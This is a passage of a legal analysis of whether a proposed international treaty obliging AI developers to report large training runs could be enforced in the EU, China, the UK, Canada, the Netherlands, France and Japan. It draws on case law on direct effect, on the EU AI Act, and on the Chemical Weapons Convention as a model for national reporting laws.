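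The Registry treaty would resemble Open Skies if it set fixed rules for developers. It would look more like Kyoto if its members could agree to phase in the duty at different speeds and dealt with missing reports only at a yearly meeting. The comparison with Open Skies is imperfect because that agreement gives airlines rights and freedoms, while the reporting clause gives developers only a duty. Gallo and Labus criticise the CJEU's habit of looking for rights. They think it should be enough that a judge can apply the rule to the dispute. The reporting clause would easily meet that standard.

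### Whether the clause can work without further measures

Under the usual test, which the CJEU set out in *Demirel* (1987), a provision of an international agreement has direct effect if, judged by its wording and the agreement's purpose and nature, it contains "a clear and precise obligation" that does not depend on any later measure. Meryem Demirel had come from Turkey to join her husband in Germany, and the city of Schwäbisch Gmünd ordered her to leave when her visa expired. She relied on the association agreement between Turkey and the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor. Its provisions on workers' freedom of movement did not help her because they only set out a programme, whose details a joint council of the parties was to work out.

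The closest match to the require clause is in *SCF* (2012). An Italian society that collects royalties for record producers wanted payment from a dentist who played background music in his surgery. A treaty on performers' and producers' rights required the states that joined it to adopt the measures needed to apply it. The CJEU concluded that the treaty's provisions depended on those later measures and had no direct effect.

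A clause can have direct effect even if a joint body has power to work out the details. In *Simutenkov* (2005), a Russian footballer in Spain relied on the EU's partnership agreement with Russia, which banned discrimination at work. A joint council was to recommend how to implement the ban, but the CJEU found the ban clear enough to apply without those recommendations. The Registry could therefore probably issue guidance on how to count FLOP without making the reporting duty conditional. A clause requiring developers to report "in the manner that the Registry shall decide" would be riskier, because a developer could argue that it had no duty to report until the Registry had decided.

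Lawyers cannot predict the outcome with much confidence. Ghazaryan's *Who Are the ‘Gatekeepers’?* (2018) shows that the CJEU sometimes examines the whole treaty first and sometimes starts with the clause, which gives it wide room for ad hoc solutions. The court has been more willing to enforce treaties against national measures than against the EU's own laws. This slightly favours the Registry, because ordering a developer to file a report would not normally require judges to strike down any EU law.

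### Fishermen against an electricity company

EDF, the French electricity company, discharged fresh water from a power station at Saint-Chamas into the Étang de Berre, a lagoon near Marseille. An association of fishermen sued to stop the plant's operations. It relied on a protocol against pollution of the Mediterranean from land, which requires national authorities to authorise certain discharges in advance. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, asked the CJEU whether that rule had direct effect.

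In *Case C-213/03 Syndicat professionnel coordination des pêcheurs de l’étang de Berre* (2004), the CJEU read the protocol's rule on discharges as requiring member states to make them subject to authorisation. It nevertheless found the rule clear, precise and unconditional, and held that "any interested party" could rely on it in national courts. It added that the protocol prohibits unauthorised discharges even of non-toxic substances if they harm the oxygen content of the water.

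This is the most encouraging European precedent for the Registry. The fishermen could rely on a rule addressed to states when suing a company, without having to show that the protocol gave them a right. On the same reasoning, a rival developer or a campaign group might persuade a French court to hear a claim that it would struggle to bring in the United States.

However, EDF was a state corporation at the time of the judgment, and the French state had entrusted it with a national service. Gáspár-Szilágyi (2015), in *The ‘Horizontal Direct Effect’ of EU International Agreements*, concludes that EDF was in effect an arm of the state, so the case does not show that a treaty can bind an ordinary private company. The CJEU did not discuss the point, and the French court had not asked about it.

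As EDF pointed out in a reply published by Agence Europe (2004), the judgment also did not establish that the company had broken the law, because the French courts still had to assess the discharges. In October 2004, in a case that relied on the same protocol, the CJEU found that France itself had failed to take adequate measures against pollution of the lagoon (*Commission of the European Communities v French Republic*, 2004).

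The protocol also differs from the require clause by attaching a condition to each discharge, so a judge knows what to stop if the authorisation is missing. The require clause obliges a government to make a rule, and a judge would have to invent that rule before applying it. A better text for direct effect would be: "No training run above 10^26 FLOP shall begin until 30 days after the Registry has received a report of it." A French judge could apply that sentence without waiting for a statute, provided that EU law allows its use against a private developer.

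### Using a treaty against a private company

The closest examples of private defendants in the CJEU's cases are sports federations. Maroš Kolpak, a Slovak handball player in Germany, challenged a German Handball Federation rule that limited how many players from outside the EU a team could field. Slovakia had not yet joined the EU, but its association agreement provided that Slovak workers "shall be free from any discrimination based on nationality". In *Kolpak* (2003), the CJEU applied that provision to the federation, a private body. Two years later, in *Simutenkov*, it did the same with the EU's agreement with Russia and a similar rule of the Spanish football federation, although that agreement did not aim at EU membership.

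Gáspár-Szilágyi does not think these judgments settle the matter, because the federations, though private, regulated a whole profession, much as a public authority might. He calls this "quasi-vertical" direct effect, since the player's position against the federation resembled a citizen's position against the state. The CJEU took its reasoning from *Bosman* (1995), in which it applied the EU's own free-movement rules to football associations for the same reason. Unlike the federations, even a large AI developer does not write the rules for other developers.

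Two older cases did involve ordinary businesses on both sides, and in both the CJEU avoided the question. *Cayrol v Rivoira* (1977) arose from a consignment of Spanish grapes with fraudulent labels. In *Polydor* (1982), record companies sued over Bee Gees albums imported from Portugal, and the British court asked expressly whether private parties could enforce the agreement with Portugal. The CJEU found that the agreement did not help the importer and left that question unanswered.

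Gallo and Labus are more optimistic. They agree that the CJEU has never explicitly answered the question, but they read *Kolpak* as implicitly accepting that a private party can use a treaty against another private party. They and Gáspár-Szilágyi disagree about how much weight to give the federations' regulatory powers. Gáspár-Szilágyi's reading seems stronger, since the CJEU's own explanation was that working conditions in sport often depend on rules made by private bodies.

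He nonetheless thinks the CJEU should now confirm that treaties can bind private parties. No general rule of EU law prevents this. In a 2006 case brought by airline associations, the CJEU found that three articles of the Montreal Convention, which imposes duties on airlines, were precise and unconditional. He also points to research on a dozen countries, which found that courts were more willing to apply treaties in disputes between private parties than against governments, because private disputes seldom interfere with public policy.

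That last argument works well for lost luggage but much less well for AI, because a duty to tell an international body about a training run is public regulation with consequences for foreign policy, even if a private company performs it. In all the cases Gáspár-Szilágyi collected, a private person or association relied on the treaty. None involved a public authority using a treaty alone to impose a duty on a company, which is the most natural way to enforce a reporting duty.

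### The comparison with directives

A developer's lawyer would probably compare the Registry treaty to a directive, a type of EU law that sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to pass the legislation. In *Marshall* (1986), the CJEU held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on an individual. It explained why more fully in *Faccini Dori* (1994), after a woman tried to cancel a contract for an English course under a directive that Italy had not implemented. The court reasoned that if she could use the directive against the company, the EU could create immediate obligations for individuals by directive, although its founding treaties allow it to create such obligations only where it has the power to adopt regulations.

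Criminal law is stricter still. Dutch prosecutors charged a café that sold carbonated tap water as mineral water, relying partly on a directive that the Netherlands had not yet put into national law. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), the CJEU held that a directive cannot create or increase anyone's criminal liability without a national law, because people must be able to know in advance what is a crime. That reason applies equally to treaties, so a French prosecutor could not safely charge the Paris developer under the company clause alone.

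Litigants can sometimes get round the rule on directives. Under *Foster* (1990), a person may rely on a directive against a body that provides a public service under state control and has special powers to do so, whatever its legal form. The CJEU has also let employees invoke a general principle of EU law, the ban on age discrimination, against private employers, but no comparable principle requires anyone to report a training run.

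Gáspár-Szilágyi warns against pushing the comparison with directives too far. The EU's founding treaties oblige member states to put directives into national law, but contain no such general obligation for international agreements. This difference is a good reason not to treat the company clause like a directive. It is a much weaker reason for the require clause, which expressly calls for national rules and so works almost exactly like a directive.

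### How the EU rules out direct effect in advance

Under *Kupferberg*, the parties can settle the effect of their own treaty, so negotiators can avoid this uncertainty. They have occasionally chosen direct effect. A 2006 agreement on a common aviation area with countries in south-eastern Europe and others requires each party to ensure that people can invoke in national courts the rights it creates. The Registry's drafters could adapt that provision to cover developers' obligations too.

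The EU has mostly ruled out direct effect in its recent agreements. Its trade and cooperation agreement with the United Kingdom provides that, apart from matters such as cooperation in criminal cases, nothing in it confers rights or imposes obligations on persons, and that nobody may invoke it directly in the parties' legal systems. Gallo and Labus found comparable clauses in agreements with Canada, Japan, Singapore, Vietnam and New Zealand, among others. However, a 2023 agreement with Kenya has no such clause.

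The EU's standard clause provides that a treaty imposes no obligations on persons. If the EU's negotiators brought it into the Registry treaty, it would cancel the company clause, which obliges developers to report. A European court would almost certainly follow the standard clause. Anyone defending the company clause would have to get an express exception for it, like the one for criminal cases in the British agreement.

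The Council of the European Union sometimes excludes a treaty's direct effect unilaterally, in its decision to sign or approve the treaty. It did this for the WTO agreements in 1994. The texts of later agreements with Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine excluded direct effect only for certain parts, such as commitments on trade in services, but the Council's decisions excluded it for the whole of each agreement.

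These decisions probably do not bind the CJEU. Antonio Saggio, an Advocate General (an independent adviser who gives the judges a public opinion before they rule), argued in *Portugal v Council* that they do not. He reasoned that, in international law, one party cannot limit an agreement's effect by its own statement unless that statement is a valid reservation. He added that, in EU law, a Council decision ranks too low to take away the courts' power to interpret and apply agreements. The judges gave their own reasons for denying direct effect to the WTO agreements, and only then observed that their conclusion matched the Council's statement.

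Ghazaryan compares the Council's practice of excluding direct effect with the US Senate's declarations that a treaty is not self-executing. A Senate declaration leaves Congress to decide the treaty's domestic effect, whereas legislation may not follow a Council decision excluding direct effect. The European Parliament must consent to many agreements and usually sees the draft decision, so it may be tacitly accepting the exclusion. Gallo and Labus agree with Saggio on the law but expect the CJEU to avoid contradicting the Council in practice.

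Critics say these exclusions leave people without a remedy when the EU breaks its promises, and move control from judges to the Commission and the Council. Defenders usually reply that the exclusions give businesses legal certainty and that most apply equally to both sides. For a reporting duty, however, the developer would welcome the exclusion, and the people left without a remedy would be those who wanted the report. An exclusion does little harm if an EU regulation imposes the same duty, but otherwise it leaves the Registry dependent on complaints to the EU.

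### The decision on the AI convention

Article 3 of Decision 2026/1080, which the Council adopted on 21 April 2026, provides that the AI convention "shall be implemented in the Union exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. Unlike the Georgian and Ukrainian decisions, Article 3 does not mention courts or rights, so a lawyer could argue that it governs how the EU performs the convention and does not settle whether the convention has direct effect. More likely, the Council expected companies to deal only with EU legislation. Either way, the convention would fail the test for direct effect because it lets each party choose how to address private actors, which is at least as much flexibility as the CJEU found in the Kyoto Protocol.

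The word "exclusively" may matter more to national legislatures. If the Council used the same formula for the Registry treaty, France could hardly pass its own reporting law to implement it, and the duty would have to go into the AI Act or another EU law. One regulation would then cover all 27 member states, but if the EU was slow to act, the French parliament could not pass its own law in the meantime.

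The EU's declaration under Article 3(1)(b) of the convention also leaves a gap that would be serious for the Registry. The EU promises to apply the convention's main chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, but this list omits training. A company that trained a huge model in Paris and kept it in its own laboratory could argue that the declaration did not cover it.

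### What the AI Act already requires

The AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is a regulation, so it binds companies without any national law. A Euratom regulation binds nuclear operators in the same way when it requires them to report their material to the Commission. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has capabilities that could pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Registry's threshold. Article 52, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (roughly, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

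The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies established elsewhere (Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The developers in California and Hangzhou therefore owe the same notice as the one in Paris if they offer their models there.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, compared with $10,000 under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act. The notification duty has applied since August 2025 and the power to fine since August 2026.

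The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems. It did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The regulation strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

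A treaty clause with direct effect would not come with the procedure that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out for cases against providers. Under that regulation, the European Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages. It can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, though steps in the investigation restart that period, normally up to ten years in total. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

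The Act is still a poor substitute for the Registry duty, because a developer can comply with it without sending the Registry anything. Suppose the Paris developer decides on 2 March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 10 March. Its notice to the Commission is due by 16 March, six days after the run begins, but its report to the Registry was due in early February.

Other gaps concern which models are covered and how the information can be used. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer that never intends to release a model may argue that it owes no notice. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for national security. In addition, the Commission must protect trade secrets. Article 78 lets it share confidential information with regulators in countries that have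 signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, but does not mention international bodies such as the Registry. The EU would need to settle whether the Registry can receive such information before sharing any with it.

### The three clauses in a European court

Suppose the EU has joined the Registry treaty but has not amended the AI Act, and the Paris developer begins its run without telling the Registry.

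| Question | State clause | Require clause | Company clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the treaty's nature and structure allow direct effect? | Depends on the rest of the treaty | Depends on the rest of the treaty | Depends on the rest of the treaty, but addressing developers helps |
| Is the clause precise and unconditional? | Yes, as a duty on the EU | Probably not, after *SCF* | Yes |
| Can a court apply it against a private developer? | No | Probably not, though *Étang de Berre* gives an argument | Unsettled |
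| What if the treaty has the EU's standard exclusion? | No duty for the developer | No duty for the developer | No duty for the developer |

Under the state clause, the EU would be in breach because the Commission had no report to send by the deadline. National courts would have nothing to enforce against the developer. They could read the AI Act in line with the treaty as far as the Act's wording allows, as the CJEU has told them to do for trade agreements that lack direct effect. But Article 52 names the Commission as the recipient and sets its own time limit, so no court could read it as a duty to inform the Registry 30 days in advance.

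The require clause would most likely not have direct effect because it depends on later legislation. A claimant could cite the fishermen's case, *Étang de Berre*, and the argument would be stronger against a state-owned developer or a public research centre with special powers. Against a private company, the claimant would have the difficult task of persuading a court to extend that case both to a clause less suited to direct effect and to a defendant that is not part of the state.

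The company clause has a real chance of being given direct effect. It is at least as precise as the discrimination rule in *Kolpak*, needs no further legislation, and specifies who must act. If a French court had doubts, it could refer the question to the CJEU, whose answer would guide courts in all the member states. The developer would reply that the CJEU has never applied a treaty to an ordinary company in this way, and that the sports cases concerned private regulators. It is hard to say from the present case law who would win.

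If the Registry won, a French judge could order the developer to file the report and to pay a sum for each day of delay, but the Commission could not use its fining powers under the AI Act to punish a breach of the treaty alone. The second paragraph of the model article, which binds developers directly, would largely settle the direct-effect question in Europe. But it is incompatible with the exclusion clause that the EU now puts in many of its agreements, so the negotiators would have to choose between them.

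## How China, the United Kingdom and other states give effect to treaties

A reporting duty could work for developers in California and Paris but still leave the Registry without reports from developers in Hangzhou or London if courts and regulators there could not apply it. Whether they can apply it depends on each state's constitution, and some constitutions barely cover the question.

### China's courts and the rank of treaties

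China's constitution specifies who makes treaties but not whether a treaty prevails over a statute. The State Council, the central government, negotiates treaties. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, the smaller body that legislates for most of the year, ratify the important ones. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) repeats this division in Article 10.

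Some Chinese scholars had hoped that the Foreign Relations Law would define the place of treaties in the legal system. Article 30 requires the state to perform its treaties in good faith and forbids treaties that conflict with the constitution. Article 31 requires the state to take appropriate measures to implement and apply treaties, without harming national sovereignty, security or the public interest. Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, finds that the law creates significant legal uncertainty about how China applies and implements treaties. "Appropriate measures" could mean a new statute, a government regulation, or a judge applying the treaty as it stands.

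An interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (2023), which took effect on 1 January 2024, removed some of the uncertainty for private disputes. It covers civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. Article 1 refers judges to the treaty rules in four statutes, on shipping, negotiable instruments, aviation and maritime traffic, and extends the same approach to other civil and commercial cases. If a treaty and a Chinese law differ, the treaty prevails, except where China has made a reservation. But under Article 7, a court must not apply a treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

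Chinese judges have long applied the UN sales convention directly to contracts between companies, much as the American court did in the case of the faulty compressors. The Organization for the Study of Treaty Law calls China predominantly dualist and says a treaty has no legal effect there until China turns it into legislation or administrative regulations, but that claim is too broad for private disputes.

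A missing report is a regulatory matter, and the Supreme People's Court's interpretation does not cover a dispute between the Hangzhou developer and a Chinese ministry. In 2002 the court issued separate rules for administrative cases about international trade. Those rules required judges to apply Chinese laws and regulations and, where a provision had two reasonable meanings, to prefer the one consistent with China's treaties. China had also promised, when it joined the World Trade Organization, to carry out its commitments by revising its laws and passing new ones.

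The company clause could still matter in a civil case. If an American customer sued the Hangzhou developer for disclosing confidential plans to the Registry, the developer could rely on the treaty under Article 1 of the interpretation, much as the California developer could in an American court. Under Article 7, the Chinese court might then have to decide whether sending details of a large training run to a body with American members harms China's security. A developer would be unwise to rely on the treaty without first asking its government.

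### How China made chemical companies report

China's rules on monitored chemicals are a better guide to how a reporting duty would apply to the Hangzhou developer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare certain industrial chemicals to an international organisation, so they have to get the data from private factories.

China's State Council issued its *Regulations on the Administration of Controlled Chemicals* in December 1995, sixteen months before the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. A table of Chinese weapons laws compiled for the United Nations cites Articles 2 and 5 to 7. Article 2 sorts the chemicals into four groups, from those usable as weapons to ordinary organic chemicals. Article 5 requires anyone who produces, sells or uses these chemicals to file data with the authorities, state the purpose and accept inspections. Articles 6 and 7 restrict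 production and require special permits for much of it. A company that hides data or refuses to file it faces a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, roughly $7,000.

A chemical company therefore reports to a Chinese authority, and the Chinese government reports to the international organisation. China took a similar approach to the ingredients of illegal drugs. The United Nations' *Regulations on Administration of Precursor Chemicals* (2007) reproduces rules that China submitted as giving effect to the drug treaties.

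Regulations also supply the penalties. Chinese law on administrative penalties allows a fine only under a law, regulation or government rule, so a treaty alone cannot authorise one. The UN table also cites Article 9 of the Criminal Law, which gives China jurisdiction over crimes described in treaties it has joined. But Article 3 allows punishment only for conduct that the law expressly makes a crime, so a prosecutor would still need a Chinese offence to charge.

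In the worked example, China could still probably impose a reporting duty sooner than the US Congress or the EU, because the State Council can adopt a regulation without a vote in the legislature. The State Council could also narrow the duty just as quickly. A require clause with a fixed date and threshold would at least let the other Parties compare the Chinese regulation with what China had promised.

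### The British rule

In the United Kingdom, ministers make treaties under powers inherited from the Crown, but only Parliament can change the law. Ministers therefore cannot create duties for companies by treaty alone, because that would let them legislate without Parliament by reaching an agreement with a foreign government.

*Walker v Baird* (1892) involved a problem similar to the Registry's. In 1890 a Royal Navy captain took over James Baird's lobster factory in Newfoundland because Britain had agreed with France not to allow new factories on that coast. Baird sued for trespass, and the Privy Council, then the highest court for British colonies, refused to accept the agreement as a defence. The government had promised France that it would restrict private businesses, but it had no legal power to make them comply.

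The leading modern authority is the International Tin Council case, *J.H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* (1989). The Council, an organisation of governments, bought and sold tin to steady the price. It ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued its member governments, relying partly on the treaty that set up the Council. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected the claims.

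Lord Oliver explained that the power to make treaties does not include the power to change the law, or to give people rights or take them away, without Parliament. Treaties, he wrote, are "not self-executing". Parliament had not made the tin treaty part of English law, so the judges could not use it to make the member governments pay the International Tin Council's debts. In English law the Council was a separate legal person, and it alone owed those debts.

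The rule applies to duties, which the Registry would want to enforce, as well as to rights, which the creditors wanted from a treaty. A British court would therefore not hold a developer in London to the company clause, even with the second paragraph of the model article. The Registry might also have trouble suing, since the Tin Council's legal personality in English law came from a British order, not from the treaty.

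In *Miller* (2017) the UK Supreme Court applied the same principle to leaving a treaty. The judges held, by eight to three, that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the EU, because leaving would remove rights and a source of law that Parliament had brought into the domestic system. The majority reasoned that ministers have wide freedom to make and end treaties because treaties do not change domestic law.

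The executive has more freedom to leave treaties in the United States, where presidents have regularly ended them on their own authority since the early twentieth century, according to *Treaty Exit in the United States*. A British government could probably withdraw from the Registry treaty on its own authority if Parliament had passed an ordinary reporting law. The London developer would still have to obey that law until Parliament repealed it.

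Parliament also has some control over ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, ministers must normally put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers cannot ratify yet, but they can start another 21-day period by explaining why they still want to proceed. The Commons can then object again. Ministers do not need a vote in favour to ratify. Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021), in *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, count this procedure as a binding approval power but concede that it is a borderline case.

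A treaty that passes through this procedure without objection binds the United Kingdom but does not change the law that applies to developers. British governments therefore usually have the necessary legislation passed before they ratify. This protects the other Parties quite well, though they may have to wait for ratification.

### Canada, and a mining company in Eritrea

Canada inherited the British rule, but treaties are harder to carry out there because the provinces have exclusive powers that a treaty cannot reduce. In 1935 the Canadian Parliament passed three laws on wages, working hours and weekly rest to carry out international labour conventions. The Privy Council struck them down in 1937. It held that working conditions belonged to the provinces and that signing a treaty did not give the federal Parliament new subjects to legislate on. Justice Holmes had decided the opposite about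 migratory birds in *Missouri v. Holland*.

A federal law on training runs could probably rely on Parliament's powers over criminal law or over trade that crosses provincial borders. The government would have to defend the law on those grounds and could not justify it by the Registry treaty alone.

Canadian courts are more receptive to customary international law, which can enter Canadian law without a statute. Eritrean workers sued Nevsun, a Vancouver mining company, saying that a contractor had forced them to work at a mine Nevsun partly owned. In *Nevsun v Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada voted five to four to let their claims under customary international law go ahead. The majority saw no clear rule that such law could never bind a company. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether Nevsun had broken that law.

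*Nevsun* is encouraging for people who want international law to apply to companies, but it is of little use to the Registry. The ban on forced labour has been a settled part of customary international law for decades, but there is no comparable practice on reporting training runs.

### Treaty provisions binding on all persons

The Netherlands has the strongest constitutional basis for a company clause. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions that by their content can be "binding on all persons" become binding once the government has published them. Article 94 requires courts to set aside any Dutch statute that conflicts with such a provision. The constitution also normally requires parliament to approve a treaty before the country joins it.

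Both articles also cover decisions of international institutions. If the Registry's members voted to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty made that vote binding, a Dutch court could apply the new figure once it was published. In the methyl bromide case, the American court treated a similar vote as a political commitment.

Dutch courts have enforced treaties to companies' disadvantage. When the national railway company asked for a ban on strikes in the 1980s, the unions relied on the right to strike in the European Social Charter. In 1986 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the charter directly to the dispute, and the railway lost. The court also held that whether the treaty makers intended a provision to have direct effect is irrelevant unless they agreed to exclude it. Otherwise, the test is whether courts can apply the provision's content as law. This approach is much more favourable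 to a treaty clause that binds companies than *Medellín*, which gave considerable weight to the treaty makers' understanding.

A later Dutch case involved a provision much like a require clause. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention provides that "each Party shall adopt and implement" effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. The Netherlands had banned smoking in cafés but exempted small ones whose owners had no staff. An anti-smoking group, Clean Air Nederland, sued the state. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court found the convention precise enough to apply and held the exemption invalid.

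The café owners then had to obey the ban without any new legislation. But Dutch law already contained the ban and provided for inspectors and fines, and the treaty only removed an exception. The same reasoning could help the Registry if the Netherlands had a reporting law that exempted, say, university laboratories. If there were no reporting law, it would not turn "each Party shall require developers to report" into one.

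A company clause would go further, since it contains the whole duty. A Dutch court could probably declare that a developer must report and order it to do so, if somebody with a sufficient interest brought the case. However, the Dutch General Administrative Law Act lets an authority impose a penalty, such as a fine, only where a statute, or rules made under one, gives it that power. Criminal punishment also requires a national provision that defines the offence.

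The Dutch example has two practical limits. The Netherlands is better known for ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, than for companies that train the largest models. Like France, it might also be unable to join the treaty without the EU. The CJEU has let national courts use their own test for parts of a shared treaty on which the EU has not legislated, but the AI Act may have left few such parts.

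### Employers in France and shopkeepers in Japan

The French parliament must pass a law authorising ratification if a treaty changes matters governed by statute. In 2012 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, set out a generous test for direct effect in a case about migrants' access to housing. A treaty provision has direct effect if it does more than regulate relations between states and needs no further measure to affect individuals. The court added that a provision can have direct effect even if it places the duty on states.

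That last point helps a badly worded company clause, since a French judge would consider more than its grammar. It does not help the state clause or the require clause, because a court would still have to find a rule for developers in them.

The closest French example of a treaty duty enforced against a private business is a dismissal case. A 2005 measure let small employers dismiss new staff without giving a reason during the first two years of employment. Linda de Wee sued after being dismissed under it. An International Labour Organization convention requires a valid reason for dismissal, except during a reasonable initial period. In 2008 the Cour de cassation held that two years was too long, set the measure aside and upheld her claim.

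Her employer had followed French legislation and still lost because of a treaty. Her claim and compensation still came from ordinary French employment law once the exception no longer applied, much as the smoking ban came from Dutch law. In 2022, however, the same court refused to apply a European Social Charter provision on unfair dismissal between private parties, because it considered that the provision needed further measures by the state.

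Punishment in France requires a statute because Article 34 of the constitution leaves it to parliament to define serious offences and their penalties. The oil company Total was convicted and fined over the wreck of the tanker *Erika* under a 1983 French law against marine pollution, although an international convention covered the same subject. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, also needed French legislation. *The Use, Abuse, and Non-Use of International Law* (2014) examines proposals to improve that legislation.

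Japan's constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully, and Japanese lawyers generally rank treaties above statutes. But its courts have been cautious about using them directly against private businesses. In 1998 a jeweller in Hamamatsu told Ana Bortz, a Brazilian journalist, to leave his shop because of her nationality. Japan had no statute against racial discrimination by shops. The following year a court awarded her 1.5 million yen, using the UN convention on racial discrimination as a standard for deciding whether the jeweller had committed an ordinary civil wrong.

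A court in Sapporo took a similar approach in a 2002 case against a bathhouse that had turned away customers who looked foreign. It held that the convention did not directly govern relations between private parties but could guide judges in applying the Civil Code, and it awarded the customers damages. This route is unpromising for the Registry because it would have to show that a missing report harmed somebody. Japan also needs legislation to impose criminal penalties, and its governments usually prepare the necessary laws before joining a treaty.

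Courts in monist states have made businesses pay because of treaties, but the successful claimants were private people with personal claims, and national law nearly always supplied part of the remedy. Air travel comes closest to an exception, because French, Dutch and Japanese courts can hold an airline to the Montreal Convention's own rules on damages. No comparable line of cases enforces a duty to file information with an international body.

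### How common each system is

Verdier and Versteeg (2015) collected data on 101 countries from 1815 to 2013 for *International Law in National Legal Systems*. They found that national systems had become more likely to give treaties direct effect and to rank them above domestic law. Over the same period, countries steadily widened the range of treaties that need the legislature's approval before ratification.

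The two trends are consistent, because a legislature has more reason to insist on voting first where a treaty can change the law by itself. For the Registry, an approval vote in the French or Dutch parliament could serve some of the functions of an implementing law, though it would not set a fine. Such votes also partly address John Yoo's concern about treaties that bypass the House of Representatives, since in many of these countries the chamber that passes ordinary laws also votes on treaties.

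A country that accepts treaties as law in general can still refuse to apply a particular clause, so a drafter could read too much into the first trend. In the survey, Verdier and Versteeg found that 16 of the 22 countries whose courts a human rights dataset rated as not independent in 2011 distinguished between self-executing and non-self-executing treaties. Hollis and Vázquez (2018), in *Treaty Self-Execution as “Foreign” Foreign Relations Law?*, ask how such doctrines move between countries and how much they change when they do. The term "self-executing" may therefore have a different meaning in a foreign judgment than in *Medellín*.

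The approval requirement was also almost unrelated to democracy in the 2015 survey. About 30% of the countries surveyed were not fully democratic, and the correlation between democracy and prior legislative approval was only 0.06.

History predicts a country's rules better. In their later study of 108 countries, Cope and colleagues found that legal origins and colonial legacies still account for most of the choices countries make about how treaties take effect. A few models developed in Western Europe, spread through empires and usually survived independence. A negotiator can therefore expect most former British colonies to need an implementing law, and has little reason to wait for them to change their constitutions.

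### The three clauses in six states

Suppose each of the six states has joined the Registry treaty in its own right and published it, but has passed no implementing law. A local developer then starts a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP without reporting it. None of the states could normally fine or imprison anyone solely for breaking the treaty, so the table covers only whether the developer has a duty that national courts would recognise.

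| State | State clause | Require clause | Company clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | No | Probably not, except as an argument in a civil case with a foreign element |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No |
| Canada | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | No, though a court might remove an exemption from an existing law | Probably yes, unless the treaty excludes direct effect |
| France | No | Probably not | Probably yes, if the French test applies and not the EU's |
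| Japan | No | No, though the clause might influence a claim for damages | Possibly, but courts have been cautious |

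## Writing the national law that makes companies report

Almost every country needs a national law to impose a reporting duty with penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model for such a law, because thousands of chemical plants now report under the national rules that implement it. It also shows the risk of delay, since the United States helped design the convention but submitted its own industry's data almost three years late.

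### From the convention to the factory

Article VI of the convention is a state clause because it obliges each party to declare its civilian work with certain chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The first declaration is due within 30 days after the convention enters into force for that party, and others follow every year. Article VII is a require clause because it obliges each party to pass criminal laws against what the convention prohibits, set up a national authority that deals with the OPCW, and tell the OPCW which laws it has adopted.

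In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the government demand the data, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) supply the details. A plant sends its declaration to the bureau, a Commerce Department agency now called the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau checks the figures and passes them to the State Department, the national authority, which sends them to the OPCW. A company deals directly with the OPCW only when inspectors visit, escorted by Commerce Department officials.

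The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to their toxicity, their history in warfare and their commercial uses. The reporting thresholds are higher for less dangerous chemicals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals* and *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* give the thresholds for the second and third lists, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the threshold for unlisted organic chemicals.

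| Chemicals | Yearly amount above which a plant must declare |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents | 100 grams produced |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 metric ton produced, processed or consumed, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | 30 metric tons produced |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons produced |

Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and to make mustard gas. It is on the second list, with a threshold of one metric ton. A plant that makes 1,200 kilograms of it in 2026 must declare that amount by 28 February 2027, using a certification form, Forms 2-1, 2-2, 2-3 and 2-3A, and a Form A. If the plant expects to pass the threshold again in 2027, it should already have declared those plans by 3 September 2026, with an extra Form 2-3C. A plant that handles more than ten times the threshold is also open to routine OPCW inspection.

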